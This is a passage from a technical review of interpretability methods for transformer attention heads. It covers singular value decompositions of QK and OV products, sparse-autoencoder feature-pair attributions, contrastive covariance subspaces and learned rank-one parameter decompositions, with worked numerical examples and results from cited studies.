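| Directionality of $W_{QK}$ | Near 0 | Training, but in one choice of coordinates |

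## Splitting the products into singular directions

A copying score or a symmetry score reduces a head to one number, although a head may do several things at once. The singular value decomposition (SVD) keeps more detail by splitting each product into at most $d_\text{head}$ simple operations, each with a strength and one direction on each side of the product. The evidence is mixed on whether these directions match anything the model represents.

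### A sum of rank-one operations

An earlier section wrote the SVD as $USV^\top$. Multiplied out, it is a sum of matrices of rank one:

$$
W = \sum_{k=1}^{d_\text{head}} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top .
$$

The vectors $u_k$ and $v_k$ are the columns of $U$ and $V$, and the singular values $\sigma_k$ are ordered from largest to smallest. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, call each term an orthogonal slice.

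In an OV product, a slice reads one number from the source, its component along $v_k$, and writes $\sigma_k$ times that number along $u_k$. In a QK product, a slice adds

$$
\sigma_k\,(x^\top u_k)(v_k^\top y)
$$

to the score of source $y$ for destination $x$. It raises the score when the two components have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs.

The QK product of the small head has two slices, with singular values 2 and $\sqrt2$:

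$$
W_{QK} = 2\begin{bmatrix}0\\1\\0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}0&1&0\end{bmatrix}
+ \sqrt2\begin{bmatrix}1/\sqrt2\\0\\1/\sqrt2\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}1&0&0\end{bmatrix}.
$$

For the destination $(1,1,0)$, the scores split up as follows:

| Source | Slice with $\sigma = 2$ | Slice with $\sigma = \sqrt2$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1,0)$, the token itself | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| $(1,0,1)$, the earlier token | 0 | 1 | 1 |

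The weaker slice adds 1 to both scores, which doesn't change the softmax output. Deleting it would leave the attention weights at 0.80 and 0.20, while deleting the stronger slice would make them equal. In another text, the weaker slice could determine the attention weights instead. For example, if the destination is $(1,0,0)$, the stronger slice adds nothing to any score.

Keeping only the largest few slices gives the closest matrix of that rank in the Frobenius norm. Another matrix of the same rank may approximate the head's behaviour better, because the norm does not depend on which vectors reach the head.

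### What the directions depend on

Changing the factors without changing their product has no effect on the SVD. Changing the scale of the residual stream does. Suppose the normalisation in front of the small head has a gain of 3 on the first coordinate and 1 on the others, and leave out its division. Folding in the gain multiplies the first row and the first column by 3:

$$
W_{QK}' = \begin{bmatrix} 9 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.
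$$

The singular values are now $\sqrt{90} \approx 9.49$ and 2. The slice that reads the second coordinate, previously the stronger one, is now the weaker. The leading direction on the destination side has changed from $(0,1,0)$ to $(3,0,1)/\sqrt{10}$.

The head's attention may be unchanged. If the first coordinate of every stream vector is a third of its former size, the gain restores it and all the scores stay the same. An analyst could also apply the gain to the vectors instead of including it in the matrix. Both descriptions are exact, but their matrices have different leading singular directions.

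In the small head, rescaling only changes the order and strength of the slices, but in general it also mixes them. For example, the matrix with rows $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ has the leading direction $(1,1)$. Applying the same gain changes this to roughly $(5.5, 1)$, which gives the original first coordinate 1.84 times the weight of the second.

A singular value measures how strong a slice would be for vectors of length 1 in the chosen coordinates. A slice with a small singular value can still dominate if the actual vectors have large components along its directions, so some researchers weight the decomposition by data.

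Singular directions are not unique when singular values are equal. If the gain were about 1.25 instead of 3, both singular values of the small head would be 2. Any perpendicular pair of source directions in the plane of the first two coordinates, with the matching pair on the destination side, would then give an equally valid SVD. When two singular values are close but not equal, rounding or a little extra training can rotate their directions by a large angle. The plane the two directions span is much more stable, so a label for either direction alone means little.

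### Reading OV directions as word lists

In 2022, researchers began to read singular directions as lists of tokens. For an OV slice, multiplying $u_k$ by the unembedding gives one number per vocabulary token, and the slice promotes the tokens with the largest numbers. Comparing $v_k$ with the embeddings gives a list for the source side.

Each slice produces two lists per side, because reversing the signs of both $u_k$ and $v_k$ leaves the slice unchanged. The words at one end of a direction might be about fire and those at the other about ice. A source with a negative component along $v_k$ promotes the opposite list from a source with a positive one. The two ends may also be unrelated, if the model uses the same direction for two things that rarely occur together.

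Franco and Crovella note that earlier work found meaning in the singular vectors of OV products and MLP weights, but not in those of QK products. One reason may be that neither word lists nor token tables can describe heads that attend by position.

Like an OV table, a word list describes only what a slice can write. It also does not show whether the slice's strength varies from one text to another.

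### Counting the slices behind a score

Franco and Crovella measured how much each slice contributes to a particular attention score. They ran GPT-2 small on 256 prompts for indirect object identification, the task on which Adhikari trained small models. They folded in LayerNorm and added the biases to the QK product as an extra coordinate. They then examined cases where a head gave more than half of its attention to one source token, excluding the first token, which is often an attention sink.

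The method treats the largest group of slices whose contributions sum to zero or less as noise, and the rest as signal. The signal slices make the largest positive contributions, and together they account for the score. Usually 20 or fewer of the 64 slices remained, and often only two or three.

The counting rule tends to give small counts because negative contributions cancel most of the positive ones. If the 64 contributions were independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0, and their total were one standard deviation above zero, the largest four or five would be enough to reach that total. A count of two or three is therefore less surprising than it sounds.

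The recurrence of the same slices is more informative. Head 8.6, which helps prevent the model from repeating the wrong name, used about six slices consistently across prompts. Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, used mainly one. Head 3.0, which detects repeated tokens, used a broad range, as expected of a head that has to compare whole tokens. When these heads were not attending strongly to a token, they used a different but also consistent set. Slice counts were also small on 256 passages from The Pile, so the result is not specific to the name task.

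Franco and Crovella then intervened on connections between heads. They took the part of an earlier head's output that lay in the later head's selected directions, and either subtracted it from the residual stream or added it a second time. The edited vectors generally had a cosine similarity above 0.999 with the originals, but subtracting the part made the model worse at choosing the right name for almost all the connections they tested, and adding it made the model better.

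The baseline used the same number of slices, chosen at random from those the rule had rejected. It is easy to beat because the rejected slices together add nothing to the score. Random directions within the head's subspace, scaled to change the stream by the same amount, would be a harder test.

### Learning which slices a task needs

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, used optimisation to choose the slices. They gave every slice in every attention head and MLP matrix of GPT-2 small a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1, kept the weights fixed, and trained the masks to minimise

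$$
\text{KL}\left[\,p \,\Vert\, p_m\,\right] + \lambda \sum_k m_k .
$$

Here $p$ is the original model's prediction and $p_m$ is the masked model's. The first term preserves the model's behaviour, and the second pushes masks towards zero.

For a QK product, lowering a mask shrinks the slice. For OV and MLP matrices, it replaces part of the slice's output with its output on a corrupted prompt, a slightly altered version of the original prompt that has a different answer. Setting the mask to zero therefore has no effect on an OV or MLP slice that responds equally to both prompts.

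Ahmad and colleagues used three tasks: indirect object identification, completing the end year of an event that began in a given year, and choosing "he" or "she" after a sentence about a named person.

| Task | Share of slices removed | KL divergence | Accuracy, full → masked | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.79 → 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Later year | 95.2% | 0.23 | – | 0.33 |
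| Gender pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.77 → 0.75 | 0.86 |

The exact-match column appears to show how often the masked model keeps the original model's top prediction. For pronouns, about 3% of the slices account for nearly all of the model's behavior. The result for years is weaker, because the masked model reproduced the original prediction only a third of the time, although a different year can still be correct. Ahmad and colleagues report a much higher KL divergence when they kept the largest slices or random ones instead, so the choice of slices matters.

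They also interpreted individual QK slices in head 9.6, which copies names in the first task. Slice 7 gave names an average contribution of 3.52 and verbs such as "went" and "gave" an average of −4.44. Slice 28 responded to names, often more strongly at the first mention. The leading slice mostly picked out the first token of the text, where its values were 20 to 25 times as large as for later tokens. These descriptions suggest that one head has several functions, but they are based on examples from the same tasks used to select the slices.

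The top tokens of an OV slice can be misleading about what it does. The leading slice of head 11.7 has a singular value of 22.07 and top tokens that include "herself", "her" and "She", but it barely distinguishes masculine prompts from feminine ones. Its average activation was 0.755 in masculine prompts and 0.774 in feminine ones, and it received a mask of 0.000013. The leading slice of head 10.9 has similar top tokens and a singular value of only 9.15, but its average activation changed from −0.273 in masculine prompts to 0.652 in feminine ones, and its mask stayed at 1.

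The slice in head 11.7 has a near-zero mask, but it still writes a vector of length about 17 (its activation times its singular value) in both kinds of prompt. The masking procedure cannot detect this contribution because the vector is almost the same in the corrupted prompt.

To test whether the selected gender slices affect the predicted pronoun, Ahmad and colleagues replaced the slices' activations with their averages from prompts of the opposite gender. At normal strength, this changed 83.5% of "he" predictions to "she" but only 4.7% of "she" predictions to "he". Doubling the singular values raised these figures to 100% and 67%, and multiplying them by five raised both to 100%.

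### When a direction matches a feature

These studies assume that singular directions correspond to features, which are directions in the residual stream that represent something and affect the model's behavior. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) investigates when this should be true.

The researchers began with a toy model in which the features are known. It stores 20 features in vectors of length 10 and learns to recover the strength of each one. Without an attention head, the model places the features in opposite pairs along ten perpendicular axes. The researchers then added a head and trained it to attend when one chosen feature was present in the destination and another in the source. After training, the head's QK product had one large singular value, and the singular directions for that value matched the two chosen features.

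A theorem describes a simplified version of this setting. Put the possible destination features in the columns of a matrix $X$. If the head should respond to the first feature $x_1$, paired with one source feature, then training gives a QK product of rank one with

$$
u_1 \propto (X X^\top)^{-1} x_1 ,
$$

and a matching formula on the source side. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, $XX^\top$ is a multiple of the identity and $u_1$ points exactly along the feature. Otherwise it may not.

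Take the two features $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and suppose the head should respond only to the first. Then

$$
XX^\top = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad
(XX^\top)^{-1}\begin{bmatrix}1\\0\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}1\\-1\end{bmatrix}.
$$

The singular direction is at 45 degrees to the feature it detects and perpendicular to the other feature, so the head does not respond to that one. A singular direction is therefore a detector for a feature and can point in a different direction from the feature. Multiplying by $XX^\top$ turns the detector back into the feature, but $X$ is unknown in a real model.

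The theorem also explains why scaling matters. Stretching the stream changes how evenly the features are spread, and therefore how closely the singular directions match them.

To estimate how uneven real features are, Franco and colleagues used directions from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to approximate a model's vectors as sums of a few learned directions. When unevenness was near the highest level they measured in GPT-2, the toy head's singular directions still had an average cosine similarity above 0.75 with the features. This is a strong but inexact match, since a cosine of 0.75 corresponds to an angle of about 41 degrees.

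Several features can each match a singular direction only if they are nearly perpendicular to one another, because singular directions are always perpendicular. When the toy model was trained with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 feature pairs relevant to the head, the relevant features became perpendicular to the rest, and all the relevant features matched singular directions. But the toy model has only one head, so its features can adapt to that head. In GPT-2 small, 144 heads and 12 MLP layers share a residual stream, and an arrangement of features that suits one head may not suit another.

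Franco and colleagues then tested a consequence of the theory in Pythia-160M, an open model with saved checkpoints from throughout training. They used the relative score, which is a source's score minus the average score of the other sources. In the small head, the relative score of the token with itself is $3 - 1 = 2$, and the stronger slice supplies all of it. If directions match features and few relevant features are present, a few slices should dominate. For contributions $c_1, \dots, c_n$, they measured this by

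$$
\frac{\left(\frac1n\sum_k |c_k|\right)^2}{\frac1n\sum_k c_k^2},
$$

which is 1 when all contributions have the same size and $1/n$ when there is only one. For independent Gaussian contributions it is about 0.64.

In heads known to take part in indirect object identification, the measure fell during training. The fall disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values. The largest contributions often came from slices with some of the smallest singular values. A few large singular values therefore cannot explain the result, and examining only the slices with the largest singular values would often miss those that contributed most.

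This is better evidence than a count of slices, because it has a suitable control. But Franco and colleagues confirmed only a consequence of matching, and did not directly compare singular directions with features in real models.

### Labelling the directions used on one prompt

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, used the slices to explain why a head attends to a particular token. Their method, ACC++, splits a token's vector into the outputs of all earlier components, then splits each output along the head's singular directions. It estimates how much each piece raises the attention weight and removes the most important pieces until the weight falls below a threshold. It treats the removed pieces as the cause of the attention. Most of the resulting signals used a single singular direction.

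The method calculates the effect on the attention weight after softmax, so it ignores contributions that raise every score equally. But all its candidates lie along singular directions, so the experiment does not show that these directions explain the attention better than another set would.

For models with RoPE, the researchers move each token's rotation into its residual-stream vector and keep a single QK product. This is possible if the query and key matrices have full rank, because for any desired query or key there is then a vector that produces it. The singular directions apply to these adjusted vectors, which depend on position, so a label based on those directions may not describe the original vector in the same way at every position.

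To label a signal, the researchers retrieved the token pairs that activated it most strongly in text from The Pile and asked a language model for a short description. A judge model was then given a mix of strongly activating and random examples and decided which ones fit the description. The researchers counted a signal as interpretable if the judge accepted the strongly activating examples significantly more often than the random ones, after correcting for the large number of tests.

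By this criterion, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Median accuracies were 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60, compared with 0.76 for sparse autoencoder features in an earlier study. The researchers point out that the criterion separates signal from noise and does not measure how good a description is. The percentages also cover only the signals that ACC++ selected on 100 prompts, not all the singular directions in a model.

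The labels still allow comparisons that a list of heads would not. When Franco and colleagues gave the model the name task in four languages, it often used the same heads but different directions within them, and circuits for related languages were more alike. Comparing only the heads would have overstated how much of the mechanism the languages share.

### Image concepts in CLIP

OV directions are easier to read in CLIP because it maps images and text into the same space, so text can describe what an image head writes. *From Weights to Concepts* decomposes the OV products in the last four layers of a CLIP image model with 16 heads per layer. The method needs no images, but it takes its concepts from an external list, ConceptNet.

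A single concept may describe a direction poorly, so the method describes each direction as a combination of several. It first picks the concept most similar to the direction, then repeatedly adds concepts that fit the part still unexplained and also resemble those already chosen. Each concept's coefficient is zero or positive. For the leading direction of head 7 in layer 22, the chosen concepts include "winterwear", "late december" and "winter buds".

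A language model rated the sets of concepts for coherence, and the method balanced coherence and reconstruction accuracy better than two alternatives. The coherence ratings are weak evidence about the directions because the method is designed to choose similar concepts. Reconstruction accuracy is the better test, and even 50 concepts could not fully reconstruct some directions. But replacing the last layer's directions with their reconstructions left classification accuracy almost unchanged.

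The most persuasive experiment edits the model. Waterbirds is a set of pictures that puts birds on backgrounds that do not match their natural habitats, so a classifier that relies on the background makes mistakes. The researchers set the singular values of directions labelled as background concepts to zero, and compared this with removing whole heads and with removing random directions:

| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
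|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Same number of random directions removed | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| Whole heads removed, chosen by an earlier method | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Background directions removed | 82.7 | 70.6 |

The labels clearly identify directions that matter for the task. However, removing whole heads achieved most of the same gain, so working with single directions added only 0.9 points overall and 2.6 in the worst group. Rescaling directions for other classification tasks improved accuracy by 1.0 point or less.

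### More features than directions

The main objection to treating singular directions as features is that a head has at most $d_\text{head}$ of them and they must be perpendicular, while a model's features need not meet either constraint. If only a few features are active at once, a model can store many more of them than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly.

A head with $d_\text{head} = 2$ is enough to show the problem. Take three features of length 1, at angles of 120 degrees to one another:

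$$
f_1 = \begin{bmatrix}1\\0\end{bmatrix}, \quad
f_2 = \begin{bmatrix}-1/2\\ \sqrt3/2\end{bmatrix}, \quad
f_3 = \begin{bmatrix}-1/2\\ -\sqrt3/2\end{bmatrix}, \qquad
W_{QK} = \sum_i f_i f_i^\top = \begin{bmatrix}1.5&0\\0&1.5\end{bmatrix}.
$$

This head gives a score of 1.5 when the destination and source contain the same feature, and −0.75 when they contain different ones. It therefore distinguishes all three features, but its SVD does not identify them. Both singular values are 1.5, so any two perpendicular directions are equally valid singular vectors.

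This objection applies even if only a few slices carry a score. No score in the three-feature head needs more than two slices, yet the slices are not the features. Franco and Crovella expect that features in real heads may similarly combine a few singular directions, which would let a head respond to more features than it has dimensions. In the toy model of Franco and colleagues, some features began to overlap once relevant features outnumbered head dimensions, although most singular directions still matched a feature.

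Whether each singular direction has its own meaning probably depends on the head. A head that attends to the previous token may need only one pair of directions, which the SVD can find. A head that detects repeated tokens has to distinguish thousands of tokens with 64 dimensions, so its singular directions cannot each stand for one token. In both cases, the SVD can show which small part of a vector produces a score on a particular text, but it cannot list everything the head represents.

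### Controls for a labelled direction

Labels for singular directions, like the eigenvalue summaries, need to be compared with results from random weights of the same shape. Beating that baseline does not show that the singular directions are special within a trained head, because any direction the head can write might produce a sensible list of words. A stricter baseline randomly rotates the singular vectors within the head's own input and output subspaces. If the rotated directions are just as easy to label, the subspaces are meaningful but the SVD has not found special directions in them.

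People and language models can both find themes in accidental groups of words, so whoever writes the labels should see the trained head's lists mixed with lists from the rotated and random baselines, without knowing which are which. A second judge should then test each label on examples that the first did not see. The 63% of signals that counted as interpretable in GPT-2 small would be more informative if compared with the percentage for rotated directions.

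Finally, removing the direction should change the behaviour that its label predicts, and do so more than removing a random direction from the same subspace with an equally large effect on the residual stream. The test should also include unrelated tasks, because a direction whose removal damages everything has no specific role. The result also depends on what replaces the direction. Setting the leading slice of head 11.7 to zero would remove its constant push towards feminine words, while replacing the slice with its average would keep that push. If two singular values are nearly equal, their directions should be removed together, since the choice of either one alone is close to arbitrary.

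## Reading the query-key product through learned features

The singular value decomposition gives a head at most $d_\text{head}$ directions, and they have to be perpendicular. Researchers can avoid both limits by keeping the merged QK product and taking the directions from vectors that a model produces on real text. They can then name what a head responds to, but the reading depends on that text as well as the weights.

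### From two vectors to pairs of features

Suppose a dictionary of features describes the residual stream. The destination $x$ and the source $y$ are then

$$
x = b + \sum_a z_a f_a + e, \qquad y = b + \sum_c z'_c f_c + e' .
$$

The $f$ are feature directions, the activations $z$ give the amount of each feature in a vector, $b$ is a constant bias, and $e$ is the error, the part that the dictionary misses. The score is bilinear, so it becomes a sum over pairs:

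$$
x^\top W_{QK}\, y = \sum_{a,c} z_a z'_c \left(f_a^\top W_{QK} f_c\right) + \text{terms that involve } b,\ e \text{ or } e' .
$$

The number in brackets depends only on the weights and the two directions. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats it as the potential for one feature to attend to another. The activations determine how much of that potential is realized in a given text.

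To expand a score of the small head, take the bias $b = (1,0,0)$ and the features $f = (0,1,0)$ and $g = (0,0,1)$. The destination $(1,1,0)$ is $b + f$, and the earlier token $(1,0,1)$ is $b + g$. The terms are:

| Part of the destination | Source part $b$ | Source part $f$ | Source part $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $f$ | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The destination's score with itself uses the first two columns and is 3. Its score with the earlier token uses the first and third columns and is 1. The pair of biases adds 1 to both scores, which softmax cancels, so the difference in attention comes entirely from the pair $f$–$f$.

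As with key and query biases, terms with $b$ on the source side cancel (if every source has the same $\sigma$), while terms with $b$ on the destination side can favour some sources.

Using a different dictionary changes how the head's score is divided into feature pairs, but not the total. For example, if $(1,1,0)$ were itself a feature and there were no bias, the score of 3 would be a single term.

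A dictionary of 32,000 features has about a billion ordered pairs for each head, but only a few features are active at once. With 50 active at each position, plus the bias and the error, the score between two tokens has $52^2 = 2{,}704$ terms. Computing these terms in factored form takes little work, because each $W_Q f_a$ and $W_K f_c$ needs computing only once.

### Feature pairs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

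The dictionaries usually come from sparse autoencoders. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) was an early attempt to trace how single autoencoder features contribute to attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) did this for Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Their earlier diagrams of the model's computation froze the attention patterns, so the diagrams showed what information moved between tokens but not why a head attended to one token instead of another.

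They trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer. For a given prompt, they first find the heads that carried information from a feature $s$ in an earlier token to a feature $t$ in the next layer. With $v_s$ and $v_t$ for the two feature directions, head $h$ contributes

$$
z_s z_t \left(v_t^\top W_{OV}^h\, v_s\right) A^h_{ts} .
$$

The OV product is used to select the heads with the largest contributions. To explain their attention, each head's attention score is then expanded through the QK product into terms for pairs of features, and the terms are sorted by size.

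With an autoencoder at every layer, each step passes through only one attention layer. Otherwise, the number of possible chains of heads between two features would grow exponentially with the number of layers between them. But the attributions through MLP layers are then no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt being analyzed.

For one prompt, "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The heads important for this prediction respond both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. Removing the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the first "Sally", only where these heads compute their keys, made the model predict generic names for aunts instead. This required editing roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. Editing fewer than half as many was enough when the attention of the remaining heads was frozen, which suggests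 that other heads normally compensate.

When "Aunt Mary Sue" replaces "Aunt Sally", two interactions independently raise the attention score. One is between "Mary" features at the destination and "token after Mary" features at the source, and the other is between features for an aunt's or uncle's name at the two positions. The cross terms are weak, so the table of interactions has rank at least 2, and a single pair of singular directions could not represent it.

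Kamath and colleagues studied how the model judges whether a statement is true. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Some heads attend from the colour back to "banana" when the two match, and others when they don't. The pair yellow–banana raises the attention score in the first group and lowers it in the second, while red–banana does the reverse. Adding a "red" feature and subtracting a "yellow" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and then compare it with the one given, but they found no clear evidence of this. The same heads seem to check sums such as $18+5=23$.

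The merged weights support this account without any dictionary. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ are mostly positive in the heads that respond to a fit and mostly negative in those that respond to a clash. (These are eigenvalues of the product itself, not of its symmetric part.)

The interventions make these accounts more convincing than the lists of pairs alone would, but they cover only a few prompts, and a head may do something else on other texts. In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the researchers found heads that attend to the correct option through a "correct answer" feature, but the dictionary's error terms obscured how the model had computed that feature. The method also has no automatic way to find the terms that keep a head from attending to a competing token, and the analysis of repeated names left out position.

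### Finding the subspace for one chosen feature

Lee and colleagues avoid training a dictionary by starting from a feature that the researcher already has in mind. They collect queries $q$ and pair each with two kinds of key. In a positive pair, the key matches the query on the feature, and in a negative pair it does not. Everything else should be the same in both. The contrastive covariance is the difference between two averages:

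$$
\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[q k^\top \mid \text{match}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[q k^\top \mid \text{no match}\right] .
$$

$\Delta C$ is a $d_\text{head} \times d_\text{head}$ matrix whose trace is the average increase in score that a match produces. An SVD of $\Delta C$ gives the directions that carry the feature in queries and in keys. Lee and colleagues estimate the feature's rank as the number of singular values needed to account for 99% of the squared norm.

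To see how the subtraction isolates a feature, let the small head's destination be $(s,t,0)$ and its source $(s',t',0)$, where each letter is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. The query is $(s,t)$ and the key is $(s',2t')$. To find the first feature, compare sources with $s'=s$ and sources with $s'=-s$:

$$
\Delta C = \begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix} - \begin{bmatrix}-1&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix} .
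$$

The products that involve $t$ or $t'$ average to zero, so only the first coordinate of each vector remains. The derivation for real heads also relies on the features being independent and averaging to zero.

Lee and colleagues tested the estimator on single heads trained to retrieve a label. Each of 16 vectors contained a label and two hidden features. A selector vector contained the same two features as one of the 16, encoded differently, and the head had to attend to that matching vector. When the two features together needed fewer dimensions than the head had, the estimator recovered both ranks. Swapping two keys' coordinates in both recovered subspaces moved all the attention from one vector to the other, but swapping their coordinates in random subspaces of the same size moved much less.

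The method failed when the features needed more dimensions than the head had, because the head then stored them in overlapping directions and the estimated ranks were wrong. Even when they had enough dimensions, the trained heads often split a feature into its separate coordinates, so what a researcher defines as one feature may be several in the model.

Lee and colleagues then studied Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 3 4B Instruct. One test used heads that pick out the items in a list that belong to a requested category. In Llama, each of five categories, such as fruits and animals, gave a matrix of rank 1. Swapping keys within the resulting five-dimensional subspace moved attention from an item of one category to an item of another, and moved far more of it than swapping within a random subspace did. Some attention stayed on the original item, so these heads also use something outside the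 subspace.

The swaps are the main evidence here, because the rank of 1 is less informative than it looks. If the query is nearly the same whenever a prompt asks for fruit, it factors out of both averages, and $\Delta C$ is approximately the outer product of the mean query and the difference between two mean keys. That product has rank 1 however the model represents fruit.

A second test used prompts that describe nine objects in labelled boxes, with a question about which box holds one of them. Earlier studies had found that models use both the order of the object-box pairs and the object's identity. The order subspace usually had rank 2 or 3, and the identity subspace had rank 9 or 10. Swapping either moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. The order subspace also worked for objects that the researchers had not queried when estimating it.

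Lee and colleagues divide individual scores in the same way. They project the query onto the order subspace, project what remains onto the identity subspace, and keep the rest as an unexplained part. Each part of the query contributes to the score, and the three contributions add up to it exactly. If the two subspaces overlap, the overlap counts toward the order subspace because it is removed first.

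The estimator uses queries and keys rather than the merged product, so it brings back the arbitrary choice of factors. Changing the factors by $G$ turns $\Delta C$ into $G\,\Delta C\,G^{-1}$. The true rank, the eigenvalues and the trace stay the same, but the singular values do not. For example, with $G = \begin{bmatrix}1&10\\0&1\end{bmatrix}$,

$$
\begin{bmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{bmatrix}2&-10\\0&1\end{bmatrix} .
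$$

The 99% rule gives a rank of 2 for the first matrix and 1 for the second, although the head computes the same scores with either. RoPE rules out most, but not all, such changes in Llama. An estimated rank of 9 or 10 is therefore partly a property of the stored weights.

### Splitting the weights into rank-one pieces

Another possibility is to learn a decomposition of the weights themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

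$$
W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top .
$$

In each piece, the vector $V_c$ reads from the input and $U_c$ gives the output. An SVD also has this form, but here the pieces need not be perpendicular and can outnumber the matrix's rows and columns.

The method trains the pieces so that the model needs only a few of them at a time. A helper network assigns each piece an importance between 0 and 1 at every token. The method then multiplies each piece by a number between its importance and 1, runs the model, and penalises any change in the output. It chooses some of these numbers at random and others by searching for the combination that changes the output most. Further penalties keep the importances low and discourage pieces that are needed often. Requiring the output to stay the same under every combination prevents two pieces from both being rated unimportant because they cancel each other.

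Splitting $W_Q$ and $W_K$ in this way also splits the QK product of each head $h$:

$$
W_{QK}^h = \sum_{c,c'} V_{Q,c} \left[\left(U_{Q,c}^h\right)^\top U_{K,c'}^h\right] V_{K,c'}^\top .
$$

The number in square brackets is the interaction between a query piece and a key piece. Each piece reads the same direction for every head in the layer, so one pair of pieces can describe behaviour that several heads share. The interaction between them still differs from head to head. In a model with RoPE, the rotation for the offset goes between the two $U$ vectors.

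In the small head, let the two query pieces read $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,0)$ and the two key pieces read $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. With a rotation of 1 radian per token, the interactions are:

| Query piece reads | Key piece reads | Source is the token itself | Source is the previous token |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0,1)$ | $(1,0,0)$ | 1 | 0.54 |
| $(1,0,1)$ | $(0,1,0)$ | 0 | 1.68 |
| $(0,1,0)$ | $(1,0,0)$ | 0 | −0.84 |
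| $(0,1,0)$ | $(0,1,0)$ | 2 | 1.08 |

This static reading shows how strongly two pieces can interact at each distance, whatever the text. The data-dependent reading multiplies each interaction by the two pieces' values on the actual vectors. If $(1,0,1)$ comes just before $(1,1,0)$, both query pieces and the first key piece have value 1, while the second key piece has value 0. The score is $0.54 - 0.84 = -0.30$, as in the earlier section on rotary positions.

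The published static reading uses data only to choose a sign for each piece. The number a piece reads can be positive or negative, so Bushnaq and colleagues use its average sign on the tokens where the piece matters. They also standardise the interactions within each head, because each head has its own softmax.

They applied the method to a model with four layers and 67 million parameters, trained on text from The Pile. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one token. In layer 1 (the second layer), 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces were in use, which makes 720 pairs to inspect. Bushnaq and colleagues describe three behaviours in this layer:

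- **Attending to recent tokens.** One query piece and one key piece, both important on more than 96% of tokens, interact most strongly at short distances. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended there strongly. Removing any other query piece made no visible difference.
- **Attending to boundaries.** The same query piece also interacts with a key piece for punctuation, newlines and similar tokens, mostly at longer distances. The range varies between heads.
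- **Recognising "it is" and "there is".** A query piece for verbs such as "is" and "seems" interacts with one key piece for "it" and another for "there", "here" and "it", mainly in a single head. The pair for "it" is crude, and can make a verb attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

The first behaviour has the strongest support, since the removal confirms a prediction from the static reading. This behaviour also shows how reading heads separately can mislead, because an analyst who labelled one head as the previous-token head would miss that other heads use the same query piece. Bushnaq and colleagues also cite the lengths of the pieces in each head as weak evidence that the pieces span heads, though those lengths depend on the choice of factors.

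The decomposition is only approximately faithful. The original model's loss on held-out text is 2.71. Removing only the leftover part of the weights raises it to 2.72. Keeping just the pieces with nonzero importance raises it to 2.94, which the original model reached after 11.8% of its training. A search for harmful combinations produced a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps but 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such a search is undesirable, so it is unclear how much this result counts against the pieces.

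However, the number of pieces in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 when the researchers varied the number available eightfold. In transcoders, which are sparse replacements for MLP layers, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. This is some evidence that the decomposition reflects the model rather than the researchers' settings, though the experiment used only one small language model.

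### Weighting the product by real inputs

Engineers who compress models try to find which parts of the QK product matter for real inputs. This also helps with interpretation, because a slice with a large singular value may have no effect on real text.

Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, keep the singular directions but rank them differently. If $v_k^U$ and $v_k^V$ are the variances of the tokens' components along the destination and source directions of slice $k$, its importance is

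$$
I_k = \sigma_k \sqrt{v_k^U\, v_k^V} .
$$

In the small head, the slice with singular value $\sqrt2$ has zero importance over the vectors $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$ because both vectors have the same first coordinate. Deleting this slice would therefore leave the attention weights unchanged. The slice with singular value 2 has an importance of 0.5.

The data made a large difference in RoBERTa-base, a bidirectional language model, on questions about news articles. The full model had an F1 score (a measure of answer accuracy) of 70.81. When Sanyal and colleagues removed slices from the heads in layers 4–7, ranking the slices by singular value alone gave a score of 20.73. Their data-based ranking gave 59.77 while keeping about ten fewer slices per head. In ViT-B, an image model, the data-based ranking's advantage was less than one percentage point.

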